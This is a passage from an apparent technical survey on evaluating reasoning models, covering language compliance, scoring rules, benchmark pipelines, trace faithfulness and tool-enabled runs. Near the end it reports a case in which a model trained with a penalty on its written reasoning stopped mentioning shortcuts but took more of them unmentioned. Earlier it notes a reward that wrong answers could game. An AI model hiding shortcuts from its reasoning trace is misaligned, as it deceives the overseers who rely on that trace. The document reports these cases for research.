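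Compliance with the requested language can differ even between two sizes of the same model. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B 70 competition problems, with the problem and all instructions in the requested language. Both models almost always reasoned in Chinese when it was requested, but almost never in Spanish, French or Arabic. For Russian, compliance was 99.2% for the smaller model and 34.6% for the larger one.

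Compliance with the requested language can also fall sharply as problems get harder. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) used PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics benchmark with four difficulty levels, and instructed each model to reason and answer in the problem's language. These are the results for the 7B distilled model that Qi and colleagues had also tested.

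| Language | Compliance, low difficulty | Compliance, medium difficulty | Accuracy, low difficulty | Accuracy, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |

Accuracy rose on the harder problems, probably because the model stopped reasoning in languages it handles badly. The harder problems may also depend less on reading everyday prose than the easy ones, which are school mathematics like MGSM's word problems, and this would help in the same languages. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss that the model had almost stopped reasoning in Bengali.

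The advantage of English also persists when a model has to work from documents in another language. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 paper, tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with questions and retrieved documents in the same non-English language. When the model also reasoned in that language, the gap with English narrowed but did not reverse.

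### Why dropping non-compliant runs biases the result

Models switch language more on some problems than on others, so dropping the traces in the wrong language leaves a biased sample. If a quarter of the "Thai" traces are in English, for example, scoring only the rest under-represents the problems on which the model tends to switch.

Let c be compliance, a the accuracy of the compliant runs and b the accuracy of the others. There are then three possible scores:

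- all runs: ca + (1 − c)b
- compliant runs only: a
- non-compliant runs counted as errors: ca

For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, with traces started in the 12 languages, these scores are 75.7%, 73.8% and 54.2%. Compliance was 73.3%, so accuracy on the non-compliant runs was (75.7 − 54.2) / 26.7, or about 81%. That is close to the model's 79.4% when its traces started in English, as one would expect if most of the non-compliant runs were in English.

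Dropping the non-compliant runs lowered the score here because they were more accurate than the rest. If a model switches languages mostly on problems it gets wrong in either language, dropping those runs raises the score.

Whether non-compliant runs are excluded or counted as errors can also decide which model scores higher. Gao and colleagues compared a version of Qwen3-4B trained to control its reasoning language with one trained only to solve problems. On MATH-500, the second scored 87.2% and the first 85.7% when only compliant runs were included. With non-compliant runs counted as errors, the second fell to 57.8%, against 85.6% for the first, because it had complied only 66.2% of the time. The losses that Barua and colleagues measured also include this penalty for non-compliance.

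### Scoring every run under its assigned language

*Intention-to-treat* analysis keeps every run and scores it under the language the evaluator assigned. The name comes from clinical trials, where researchers compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, including those who never took it. Zhu and Wang adopt this rule in their protocol because the evaluator chooses the assigned language, while the language a detector finds is a result of the run. They report compliance separately. Truncated runs, empty traces and timeouts also stay in the analysis. Evaluators may repeat a run only if it failed for an unrelated technical reason before the request reached the model.

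An invented example shows how the two analyses can disagree. A model attempts the same ten Thai problems twice, once told to reason in Thai and once told to reason in English. It always reasons in English when told to, but on the four hardest problems it also reasons in English when told to use Thai.

| Problems | Trace when told to use Thai | Correct when told to use Thai | Correct when told to use English |
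|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Thai | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | Thai | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 7 and 8 | English | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 9 and 10 | English | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

By intention to treat, telling the model to use Thai instead of English lowers its score by 10 points, from 80% to 70%. Dropping the four non-compliant runs raises the Thai score to 5 out of 6, or 83%, which looks slightly better than English only because it compares Thai on six easier problems with English on all ten. The model solved all six of those problems when told to use English.

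A developer deciding whether to add the instruction can use the intention-to-treat result, which measures how the instruction affects accuracy. The 83% measures only how often an answer is right when the model does write a Thai trace. A teacher who needs correct answers with Thai working would want a third figure, 50%, which counts the non-compliant runs as errors.

None of these figures measures how well the model would do if it reasoned in Thai on all ten problems. Comparing results on only the six shared problems is fairer than comparing six with ten, but it leaves out the problems where the model switched languages. To measure performance on those, an evaluator has to make the model reason in Thai, for example by supplying an opening sentence in Thai, and then check that it continued in Thai.

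### When almost no runs comply

If a model completely ignores an instruction, an intention-to-treat comparison will show almost no effect, however badly the model reasons in the requested language. This matters for a small experiment that Li and colleagues published in September 2026. They gave Qwen3-4B English problems and asked it to reason in one of six languages. The table shows the results for a version they fine-tuned on reasoning traces in all six, with 120 runs per language (30 problems, four attempts each).

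| Language requested | Compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 56.7% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Spanish | 2.5% | 59.2% |
| French | 0.8% | 56.7% |
| Arabic | 0.0% | 54.2% |
| Russian | 94.2% | 46.7% |

Li and colleagues describe accuracy as essentially flat and conclude that the model could still solve the problems when it did not switch language. The results support that conclusion, but they don't show that the language of reasoning is unimportant. Accuracy stayed flat for Chinese, Spanish, French and Arabic, but the model almost never reasoned in those languages when asked to. It complied only with the request for Russian, where its accuracy was 10 points lower than in English. That difference is uncertain, since its standard error would be about 6 points if all the runs were independent.

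In the experiment, the same fine-tuned model reasoned in Chinese 99.9% of the time when the problem was in Chinese, but never when the problem was in English and only the instruction asked for Chinese. An evaluator who wants English questions with reasoning traces in another language (cell C3 of Zhu and Wang's design) may therefore be unable to get them from such a model by asking.

### Training a model to use another language

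Training can change the reasoning language much more reliably than an instruction can. Qi and colleagues found that training on 100 example traces per language brought the 7B distilled model's compliance to nearly 100% in Thai and Telugu and about 80% in Japanese. Accuracy fell, and using 250 examples recovered little of the lost accuracy.

Later studies used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. In August 2026, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters in 11 languages in *GRPO Beyond English*. A correct answer earned a reward, plus a bonus half as large if the trace was in the chosen language, which was English in some runs and the language of the problem in others.

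The rewards largely determined the reasoning language. On problems in the training languages, models rewarded for reasoning in English did so in 90.7% of their traces, and models rewarded for reasoning in the problem's language did so in 94.9%. Rewarding English gave higher accuracy, but the average advantage was only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

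These averages leave out the hardest cases. The reward can work only if a model sometimes uses the language already, so Dobler and colleagues trained for a language only when at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces were in it. They also compared the two rewards only where both succeeded in controlling the language. The small gap is good evidence about languages that a model can learn to reason in through this training, but the gap may be larger for other languages.

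Li and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B through several stages of training. They first fine-tuned it on traces in six languages, then used reinforcement learning with different rewards. The figures are averages over Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, and each problem was in the language requested for the trace.

| Version | Accuracy | Compliance | Did not finish | Correct, compliant and finished |
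|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% |
| After multilingual fine-tuning | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Then rewarded for correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Then rewarded for correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model reason in the requested language, but it lowered accuracy and made many traces loop without ending. Accuracy on English problems also fell, by 8.8 points after multilingual fine-tuning and by 9.2 points after fine-tuning on English traces alone, so the loss was not specific to reasoning in other languages.

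The last two rows give the best evidence of how much the language itself lowers accuracy. One version mostly reasoned in English and the other almost always used the requested language, yet their accuracy differed by only 0.4 points. This suggests that much of the loss Qi and colleagues measured came from forcing models to use languages they had not learned to reason in.

The form of the reward also mattered. Li and colleagues first used 0.7C + 0.3ℓ, where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is the share of the trace in the requested language. A wrong answer with a trace entirely in that language could earn 0.3, and such answers came to account for 44% to 82% of all the reward. Li and colleagues then switched to C(0.7 + 0.3ℓ), which gives wrong answers no reward.

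In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (September 2026), Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues dispute that reasoning in the user's language has to reduce accuracy. They trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model on a mixture of English reasoning, reasoning translated into 44 other languages, and multilingual instructions without reasoning. Compliance exceeded 93% across 60 languages, including some for which the model had seen no reasoning traces, and they report little loss of performance. This is strong evidence that high compliance can extend to many languages, but the accuracy result may not apply to leading models, which have more reasoning ability to lose.

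Jinnai's results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason in Japanese are less favourable. The model was at best level with comparable models reasoning in English, and it did worse on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath. It also scored below the model it was built from on Japanese commonsense morality (86.7% against 88.3%). Its score fell on a translated American and British morality test too, so Jinnai argues that training focused on mathematics and code weakened its social judgment in general.

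Small accuracy differences between trained models may be due to chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model on the same Greek data three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The traces were almost entirely in Greek in all three runs. A single training run is therefore enough to show a large change in compliance, but not an accuracy loss of a few points. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so the true loss could be moderate even though they measured a difference of only 0.4 points. Dobler and colleagues averaged over many training runs, so chance affects their results less.

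### Closed models

Users of closed models often cannot write the start of a trace, just as they often cannot force an answer, so they cannot use the forced version of this mode. Evaluators can still ask for a language, but they cannot measure compliance if the provider hides the trace. Zhu and Wang therefore exclude models with hidden traces from their main analysis.

A score from such a model can still show how the instruction affects accuracy. The score should carry a label such as "asked to reason in Thai, compliance unknown", even if the reply contains Thai steps, because the model may have solved the problem in English before writing them.

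## Recording the reasoning trace apart from the final answer

Readers can check which mode a run followed only if the evaluator kept what the model wrote and marked where the reasoning ended and the answer began. A closed model with a hidden trace is the extreme case, because the evaluator has no reasoning to keep. The boundary between reasoning and answer also affects the score, since a scorer that searches the wrong part of the output can mark correct answers wrong or wrong answers correct.

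### How outputs arrive

| Form of the output | What the evaluator can store | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One free text | Everything the model wrote | The scorer takes a number or letter from the reasoning as the answer |
| Text with tags around the reasoning | Everything the model wrote | The harness applies a rule meant for the answer to the reasoning as well |
| Separate fields for trace and answer | Both, if the harness saves both | The harness saves only the answer, and a reasoning run looks like an answer-only run |
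| Answer with a hidden or summarised trace | The answer, usually a count of reasoning tokens, sometimes a summary | Nobody outside the developer can check the trace |

A prompted chain of thought normally arrives as free text, with the answer somewhere near the end. Open-weight models with built-in reasoning usually write it between a pair of tags, which makes the trace easy to cut out, provided the harness lets the model reach the closing tag. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran Qwen3.6-35B on RedSage-Bench, a set of cybersecurity questions with a rule that stops generation at the first line break. The rule suits single-letter replies, but the model produced a line break inside its reasoning, so the harness stopped it before it had answered, and it scored 0.0%. When they removed the rule, gave the model enough tokens to finish and cut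 out the reasoning before extracting the answer, it scored 85.9%.

Commercial providers usually return the answer and the reasoning as separate parts of a response, but the reasoning part may not contain the trace. OpenAI hid the raw trace of its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 and returned only the number of reasoning tokens. In 2025, Anthropic started returning summaries of its Claude 4 models' reasoning instead of full traces, and Google started offering summaries of Gemini 2.5's reasoning.

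A summary is a poor substitute for the trace because it leaves steps out and may be written by a different model or in a different language. Running a language detector on it, or checking it for errors, tests the summary rather than the trace. The token count is more useful because it covers the hidden text. When Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max with built-in reasoning off, they confirmed that the provider had billed no reasoning tokens for any of the 39,300 requests. This shows that the reasoning field was empty, but not that the model answered directly, since it often reasoned in its ordinary reply.

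A harness can log the reasoning trace separately from the final answer. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, stores reasoning as a separate content type within a model's message, next to the text of the reply. It also logs token usage, tool calls and the reason the model stopped. If a harness joins everything into one string, later readers have to guess where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

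### Strict and content scoring

After the harness finds the right part of the output, the scorer still needs a rule for reading it. Ariel and colleagues scored their outputs in two ways. Their prompts asked for the final answer in a box, and *strict scoring* accepted only correct answers in that form. On GSM8K, the box also had to be on the last line and contain a single answer. *Content scoring* also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, using extraction rules written for each task.

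A lenient rule could credit answers the model never gave. To test this, three of the paper's authors read a sample of outputs without seeing how either rule had scored them. The sample included 215 outputs from GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard that content scoring had marked correct and strict scoring had marked wrong. They judged 98.1% of these correct (95% interval 95.3% to 99.3%). This is good evidence that content scoring rarely gives undeserved credit when the two rules disagree, though raters from outside the project would have made the evidence stronger.

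The choice of rule matters most when it affects two modes differently. On HotpotQA, about a fifth of the requested answers had no usable box, and another 5.5% copied the placeholder from the instructions, usually after the answer. Forced answers could not have either problem, because the evaluators had already written the opening of the box.

| HotpotQA | Strict scoring | Content scoring |
|---|---|---|
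| Accuracy, requested answer | 41.8% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy, forced answer | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Pairs of models that changed order with the baseline, of 406 | 142 | 84 |

Under strict scoring, forcing an answer seems to add 9.7 points. Most of that is formatting, and content scoring reduces it to 2.2.

Strict scoring can also make learning the answer format look like better reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, showing the models five example questions with bare answers raised their requested accuracy by 21.7 points under strict scoring but only 1.4 under content scoring. The examples mostly taught the models to use the box, raising the share of replies in the required format from 56% to 99%. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B left out the box in 81% of its requested answers on GSM8K, so its strict score there is a poor measure of its arithmetic.

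Strict scoring is still right when the format is part of the task. If another program has to read the answer, a correct number in the wrong place is a failure. Otherwise, content scoring is better evidence of what a model can solve. Publishing both scores shows how much of a difference comes from format.

### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues traced these effects through every stage of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, using 48,662 questions and ten models. For each benchmark, they compared the original procedure with a standardised one. They describe a score as the result of a chain of steps:

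Sˣʸ(m) = Aʸ(Eʸ(Gˣ(m)))

Gˣ(m) is the set of outputs that model m generates, E extracts and scores the answers, and A combines the results into one number. The letter x indicates whether the outputs came from the original prompts and generation settings (o) or the standardised ones (s). The letter y indicates whether the evaluators read the outputs with the benchmark's own rule (o), a fixed pattern-matching rule (r), or a language model as judge (j). The evaluators calculated four of the six possible combinations.

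| Score | Outputs | Rule for reading them |
|---|---|---|
| Sᵒᵒ | Original | The benchmark's own |
| Sᵒʳ | Original | Pattern matching |
| Sˢʳ | Standardised | Pattern matching |
| Sˢʲ | Standardised | Judge |

Sᵒʳ and Sˢʳ differ only in the outputs, while Sˢʳ and Sˢʲ differ only in how the evaluators read the outputs. Each comparison uses the rank correlation between the two orderings of the ten models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

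| Benchmark | New outputs, same rule | Same outputs, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| AthenaBench | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| SecBench | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| SecEval | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| MMLU-CS | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SECURE | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| CyberMetric | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Changing the outputs reordered the models more on the first five benchmarks in the table, and changing the rule reordered them more on the other three. Better extraction alone would therefore not have fixed most of these rankings. But with only ten models, a few swaps can change a correlation a lot, so small differences between the columns mean little. Some combinations are also missing, such as the benchmark's own rule applied to the standardised outputs, so nobody can tell whether that rule would have worked with better prompts.

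Individual models' scores show both effects. The released code for RedSage-Bench applies three rules to each reply, with no indication of which is official. The table compares these rules with two other procedures.

| RedSage-Bench procedure | Primus-Merged | Gemma-4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply must match the answer | 0.3% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Reply must start with the answer | 80.0% | 45.6% | 86.6% |
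| Pattern matching finds the letter | 79.0% | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| Most probable option, no reply | 73.8% | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| Standardised outputs, read by the judge | 75.1% | 86.9% | 87.3% |

Primus-Merged, a small model trained for cybersecurity, often gave the right letter and then kept writing. The first three rows use the same stored replies, so the whole difference between 0.3% and 80.0% comes from the rule for reading answers. A lenient rule was not enough for Gemma-4, whose score rose from 45.7% to 86.9% only when new prompts and settings produced different replies. Which of the two models scores higher depends on the row. Comparing option probabilities instead of reading replies is not neutral either, since it raised Gemma-4's score and lowered Qwen3.6's.

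How the scorer treats unreadable replies can matter just as much. On a CTI-Bench task that asks for the type of weakness behind a software flaw, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies contained an answer the rule could extract, and both were correct. The benchmark left unreadable replies out of the total and reported 100.0%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%, and the standardised procedure gives 70.9%. Neither 100.0% nor 0.2% is a usable estimate of the model's ability, but the 0.2% at least alerts the reader that something went wrong.

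### When the rule and the mode interact

An extraction rule can favour one prompting mode even if every run uses it. In one AthenaBench task, the model lists the attack techniques in a description, and the scorer reads only the last line of the response. A model that reasons step by step may name the right techniques in its reasoning but leave some out of that line. Berriche and colleagues ran the task with a plain prompt, with examples and with a chain of thought. The three scores differed by up to 40 points for a single model, and by 7 points for the median model. A chain-of-thought gain measured this way would partly reflect where the model put its answer.

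A scorer that reads the whole output can mistake part of the reasoning for the final answer. On the SECURE benchmark, Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options before discussing them. The scorer took the first letter it found, which was usually the "A" at the top of the copied list.

The standardised procedure uses GPT-5.4 as the judge. The harness first removes any tagged reasoning. The judge then extracts the answer the model committed to, without correcting it, and compares it with the reference. In one case, Llama-3.3 named the correct weakness early in its reply, then contradicted itself repeatedly and never settled on an answer. The judge recorded no answer and marked the question wrong. A rule that credited any mention of the correct answer would have marked it right, but a model could raise its score under that rule by listing every option.

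Human checkers agreed with the judge on all 80 decisions in a random sample and on 113 of 120 in a sample chosen to be difficult. Because the judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the ten models under test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models' outputs on almost all the tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. These results are strong evidence for using a model judge on questions with short, definite answers, but not for the harder task of judging whether an argument is sound.

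### What a record of one question needs

Evaluators who keep a model's outputs can apply a new extraction rule without rerunning the model, although a new prompt or token budget still requires new runs. They can also read the outputs to find faults that an average hides. In the audit, SecEval limited replies to five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The scorer searched the error messages for the letters A to D, found a few, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. Anyone who opened one stored reply would have seen the cause. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

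For a later reader to check the mode, the record of each question needs at least these items.

| Item | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, including any system message and prefilled words | Whether the evaluator requested or forced the answer, and in what language the instructions were |
| Raw output | Whether a different extraction rule would change the score |
| Reasoning trace, or a note that the provider hid it | Whether the model reasoned, and how |
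| Extracted answer and the rule that found it | Whether the scorer read the right part |
| Token counts for trace and answer | How often an answer-only run came back long, and how much hidden reasoning took place |
| Stop reason | Whether the model finished or ran out of tokens |
| Detected language of the trace, with the detector's name | Language compliance |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the model searched, and whether it found the benchmark's own answers |

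Evaluators need to record separate token counts for the trace and the final answer. A total of 800 tokens could be a long trace followed by a bare answer or an empty trace followed by a worked solution, and an evaluator has to distinguish the two to know whether switching off built-in reasoning worked. The trace's detected language is the least essential item for open models because it can be recalculated later from the trace, but it can't be recovered if the trace is hidden.

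A shared format would make such records easier to reuse. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one and describes a public database that held results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in June 2026. Each main record covers one run of one model and lists who ran it, how they accessed the model, which generation settings they used, and what each metric means. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. An optional companion file holds one entry per question.

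The companion file covers much of the list above. It can store prompts, outputs, reference answers, scores and other metadata, along with complete tool calls for models that use tools. Later versions of the schema can add fields for reasoning models. The schema's overview does not list the stop reason or the detected language of the trace among the standard contents, so evaluators who want readers to verify a mode should include both. If each contributor labels them differently in the general metadata, software cannot compare them across runs.

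The larger limitation is that the file is optional. Batzner and colleagues made it optional so that the database could include old and incomplete results. About 71% of its runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and a score copied from a paper usually comes without the model's outputs. Even the provider or software that ran the model is unknown for about 99% of runs. The format therefore makes it possible to check the prompting mode of a new run, but not of most existing scores.

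Publishing every output reveals the benchmark's questions and answers, which developers can then train on, deliberately or not. Berriche and colleagues send only overall scores and settings to the shared database, partly to make it harder to tune a model to the benchmarks. A reasonable compromise for a private benchmark is to store complete records, publish a sample, and give outside auditors access to the rest.

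### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A stored trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They cannot observe that process directly, so they change the trace and see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after they delete half of the steps or insert an error, the answer probably did not depend on the steps they changed.

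Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied both changes across languages. They tested open models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 series on MGSM and on a version of MMLU in 15 languages. The models depended on their traces more in other languages than in English, and larger models depended on them less. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) likewise argues that traces are more faithful in languages with less training data.

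A likely explanation is that the models could solve fewer of the problems in those languages without written steps, and so had to use what they had written. Their reasoning in those languages was not necessarily better. Forced answers in each language would test this explanation. If a model's forced accuracy is high in English and low in Swahili, damaging the trace should change its Swahili answers more often than its English ones.

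Zhao and colleagues also compared which questions a model solved in each language. Their consistency measure for two languages is

consistency = questions correct in both / questions correct in at least one

Suppose a model scores 70% in both German and Korean on 100 questions. If it solves the same 70 questions in each, consistency is 100%. If the overlap is as small as possible, it solves 40 questions in both languages and all 100 in at least one, so consistency is 40%. Equal accuracy can therefore hide large differences in which questions the model solves in each language. In the reported results, consistency was higher between Indo-European languages, such as English, German and French, than between those languages and others.

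To find out whether the traces caused such differences, they took the trace a model had written for a question in one language, placed it after the same question in another language, and had the model give only the final answer. In one version, they first translated all the traces into English so that the traces differed only in content. Swapping traces comes closer to comparing the same reasoning in two settings than instructing a model to reason in Thai or English does.

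Trace quality varied by language, as expected, but accuracy also depended on the language of the question when the trace was identical. A model can therefore lose accuracy when it goes from a finished trace to an answer, even if the trace is perfect. Some of the effect may come from swapping the traces, since a trace the model did not write for that prompt is an unusual input.

### Correct answers with reasoning that does not support them

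A reader can also check whether the steps support the answer, regardless of what caused the model to give it. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) examined this in about 65,000 traces from six models answering Global MMLU questions. The questions covered seven fact-heavy subjects, such as history and politics, in six languages.

A judge model, Llama-4-Scout, read each trace in English translation with the final answer removed and inferred which option the reasoning supported. A trace counted as inconsistent if the judge's option differed from the evaluated model's answer. The table gives the range of inconsistency rates across the six models.

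| Language | When the answer was correct | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% to 2.0% | 3.4% to 12.9% |
| Spanish | 0.7% to 2.4% | 8.1% to 17.1% |
| Ukrainian | 0.7% to 1.9% | 9.0% to 20.6% |
| Arabic | 0.9% to 2.1% | 13.3% to 21.8% |
| Hindi | 1.0% to 2.7% | 11.6% to 27.0% |
| Korean | 6.3% to 8.9% | 18.0% to 28.1% |

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is at least twice as common in languages with non-Latin scripts. Their table broadly supports a gap for wrong answers. For correct answers, almost the entire gap comes from Korean, while Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian are close to English and Spanish. A problem with the Korean translations could produce the same pattern. Ovalle and colleagues report checking only 30 translations by hand, all from Spanish.

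The judge is another weakness, because it agreed with the human consensus about which answer a trace supported in only 62.5% of 24 cases. In one of the paper's examples, a trace rejects option A and argues for option D, but the judge chose A. The judge's instructions also required it to pick the most likely option even when the support was weak, so it may have passed many poor arguments. The study is good evidence that some correct answers come with reasoning that supports a different answer, but it does not reliably measure how often this happens in any language.

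In every language and for every model, the trace and the answer disagreed much more often when the answer was wrong, so an evaluator could use disagreement to select outputs for a closer look. Disagreement can also reveal an extraction error, in which the scorer picked up the wrong letter.

### Scoring the trace or the answer

One reason to score traces is that a model can get an answer right by luck or for bad reasons. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average, and checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish these guesses from sound reasoning. Unlike a score for the final answer, a trace also shows where a model went wrong.

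One argument against scoring traces is that it costs more and is less reliable than scoring answers. Checking an answer against a key gives the same result every time, while the judge's scores in the Global MMLU study often differed from people's. Trace scores are also unavailable for answer-only runs and for models whose reasoning is hidden, so a benchmark that required traces would exclude many of the leading models.

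Scoring the trace also risks changing what models write in it. In October 2026, Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who counted only the mentions would have reported a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

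Developers train models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a widely used score for reasoning traces could, over time, have an effect similar to a training penalty on those traces, even though evaluating a finished model does not change it. The traces would then look better but be worse evidence of what the model does.

For most benchmarks, the answer should determine the main score, even when the trace is available. Evaluators can grade a sample of traces separately, with human checks in each language, and publish how often the reasoning supports the answer. They should not average the two scores, because a model with correct answers and poor explanations could then score the same as a model with the opposite problem. Where the explanation is part of the product, as in tutoring, evaluators can require both the answer and the explanation to be right and report the share of questions that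 pass. They should then grade the steps the student will see, which may be quite different from the trace.

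## Search-enabled runs and what their scores measure

In a *search-enabled run*, the model can query a search engine and usually open the pages it finds, so some of the text it works from comes from outside, whereas a reasoning trace contains only text the model wrote. In a *closed-book run*, the model has only the question and what it learned in training. A correct answer in a search-enabled run gets the same score whether the model found it on a page or already knew it and only checked it.

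### The parts of a search-enabled run

The label "with tools" leaves most of the prompting mode unspecified. The table compares three setups. Two are developers' own runs on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes one, and the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the other. The third is the harness from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of models that search the web.

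| Part | Mythos Preview | DeepSeek-V4 | Study harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Web search | Web search | Web search through serper.dev, up to 10 results per query |
| Page reading | A tool that fetches pages | No separate tool listed | Full pages, summarised for a goal the model states |
| Code | Code execution, including code that calls other tools | Python | Python |
| Limits | 3 million tokens in total, with the context compressed every 50,000 | 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context | 250 steps and 256,000 tokens of context |

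A full specification also needs the date of access, because pages and search rankings change, and a list of blocked sites, because some pages contain a benchmark's answers. It needs to state whether the model must search or may choose to, and what happens when the model runs out of steps. In the third setup, the model then gets a final request for an answer, so it can still score. Even in that setup, access to Python, Google Scholar and Google Maps depended on the model, according to the study's appendix.

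All three setups combine search with code, so the gain from "tools" can't be credited to search alone. In Anthropic's system card, "tools" means search and code on Humanity's Last Exam, but Python and an image-cropping tool on the tests of reading charts and figures. On FigQA, which uses figures from biology papers, those tools raised Mythos Preview's score from 79.7% to 89.0%, a larger gain than search and code together produced on Humanity's Last Exam. The two benchmarks are very different, but the FigQA result shows that code can add many points without search.

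### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which DeepSeek (2026) released in August as an upgrade for work with tools, scored 42.7% without them and 60.0% with them. Those two figures and the rest of the table come from DeepSeek's model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

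| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3% | 63.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.5% | 54.7% | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preview version | 37.7% | 48.2% | 10.5 |

The score without tools is evidence of what a model knows and can work out within its token budget, while the score with tools also depends on the particular harness used. The difference between the scores is the effect of the tools and harness together, plus anything else that changed between the runs. For DeepSeek's preview version, the context limit rose from 384,000 tokens to 512,000 when the tools were on, so a little of the gain could come from extra room to reason.

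In the table, tools add more than twice as many points to the score of DeepSeek's August model as to Mythos Preview's, partly because Mythos Preview had less left to gain. The ratio is smaller when measured by the share of errors removed, which was 30% for DeepSeek and 18% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reviews the transcripts and marks an answer wrong if the model retrieved it from a source about the exam. This can only lower the score with tools, and DeepSeek's description of its search setup mentions no such check. DeepSeek's gain from tools grew from 10.5 points in the preview to 17.3 in August. The growth could come from a better model, a better harness or both, since the August model card doesn't say which tools the model had on this benchmark.

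The choice of harness can change a model's score by more than any gap in the table. *DeepSeek-V4* lists Kimi K2.6 at 54.0% with tools, the highest of the six models it compares. In the harness of *LiveBrowseComp*, the same model scored 34.7%, the lowest of the five models that appear in both comparisons. GPT-5.4 scored 52.0% in one and 51.9% in the other. One possible reason for Kimi's lower score is that the second harness never summarises or discards old context, which may hurt a model that relies on this. Within DeepSeek's own harness, the gain from tools hardly varied, staying between 10.2 and 10.9 points for two sizes of the preview model at two effort levels each.

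Safeguards may also change how much a model's score rises with tools. According to a Hacker News comment listing results from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, a gain of 5.5 points. Fable 5 has the same weights but stronger restrictions on what it may answer, and its listed gain is 9.7 points. If these figures are accurate, two versions of one model can show different gains without differing in their ability to search.

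Reports on the newest models sometimes omit scores without tools. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives only results with tools: 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Opus 5.5, 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 leads its predecessor by 8.6 points, but a reader can't tell whether it knows more, reasons better or searches better. DeepSeek's model card gives 60.0% for an open-weight model from August, which is higher than Astra's score, but this is weak evidence for comparing the two models because the scores come from different developers' reports.

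### When the model chooses whether to search

Most search-enabled runs let the model decide whether to search. If it searches on a share *s* of the questions, with accuracy *a* on those and *b* on the rest, its score is

S = sa + (1 − s)b

A low score can therefore come from searching badly or from not searching.

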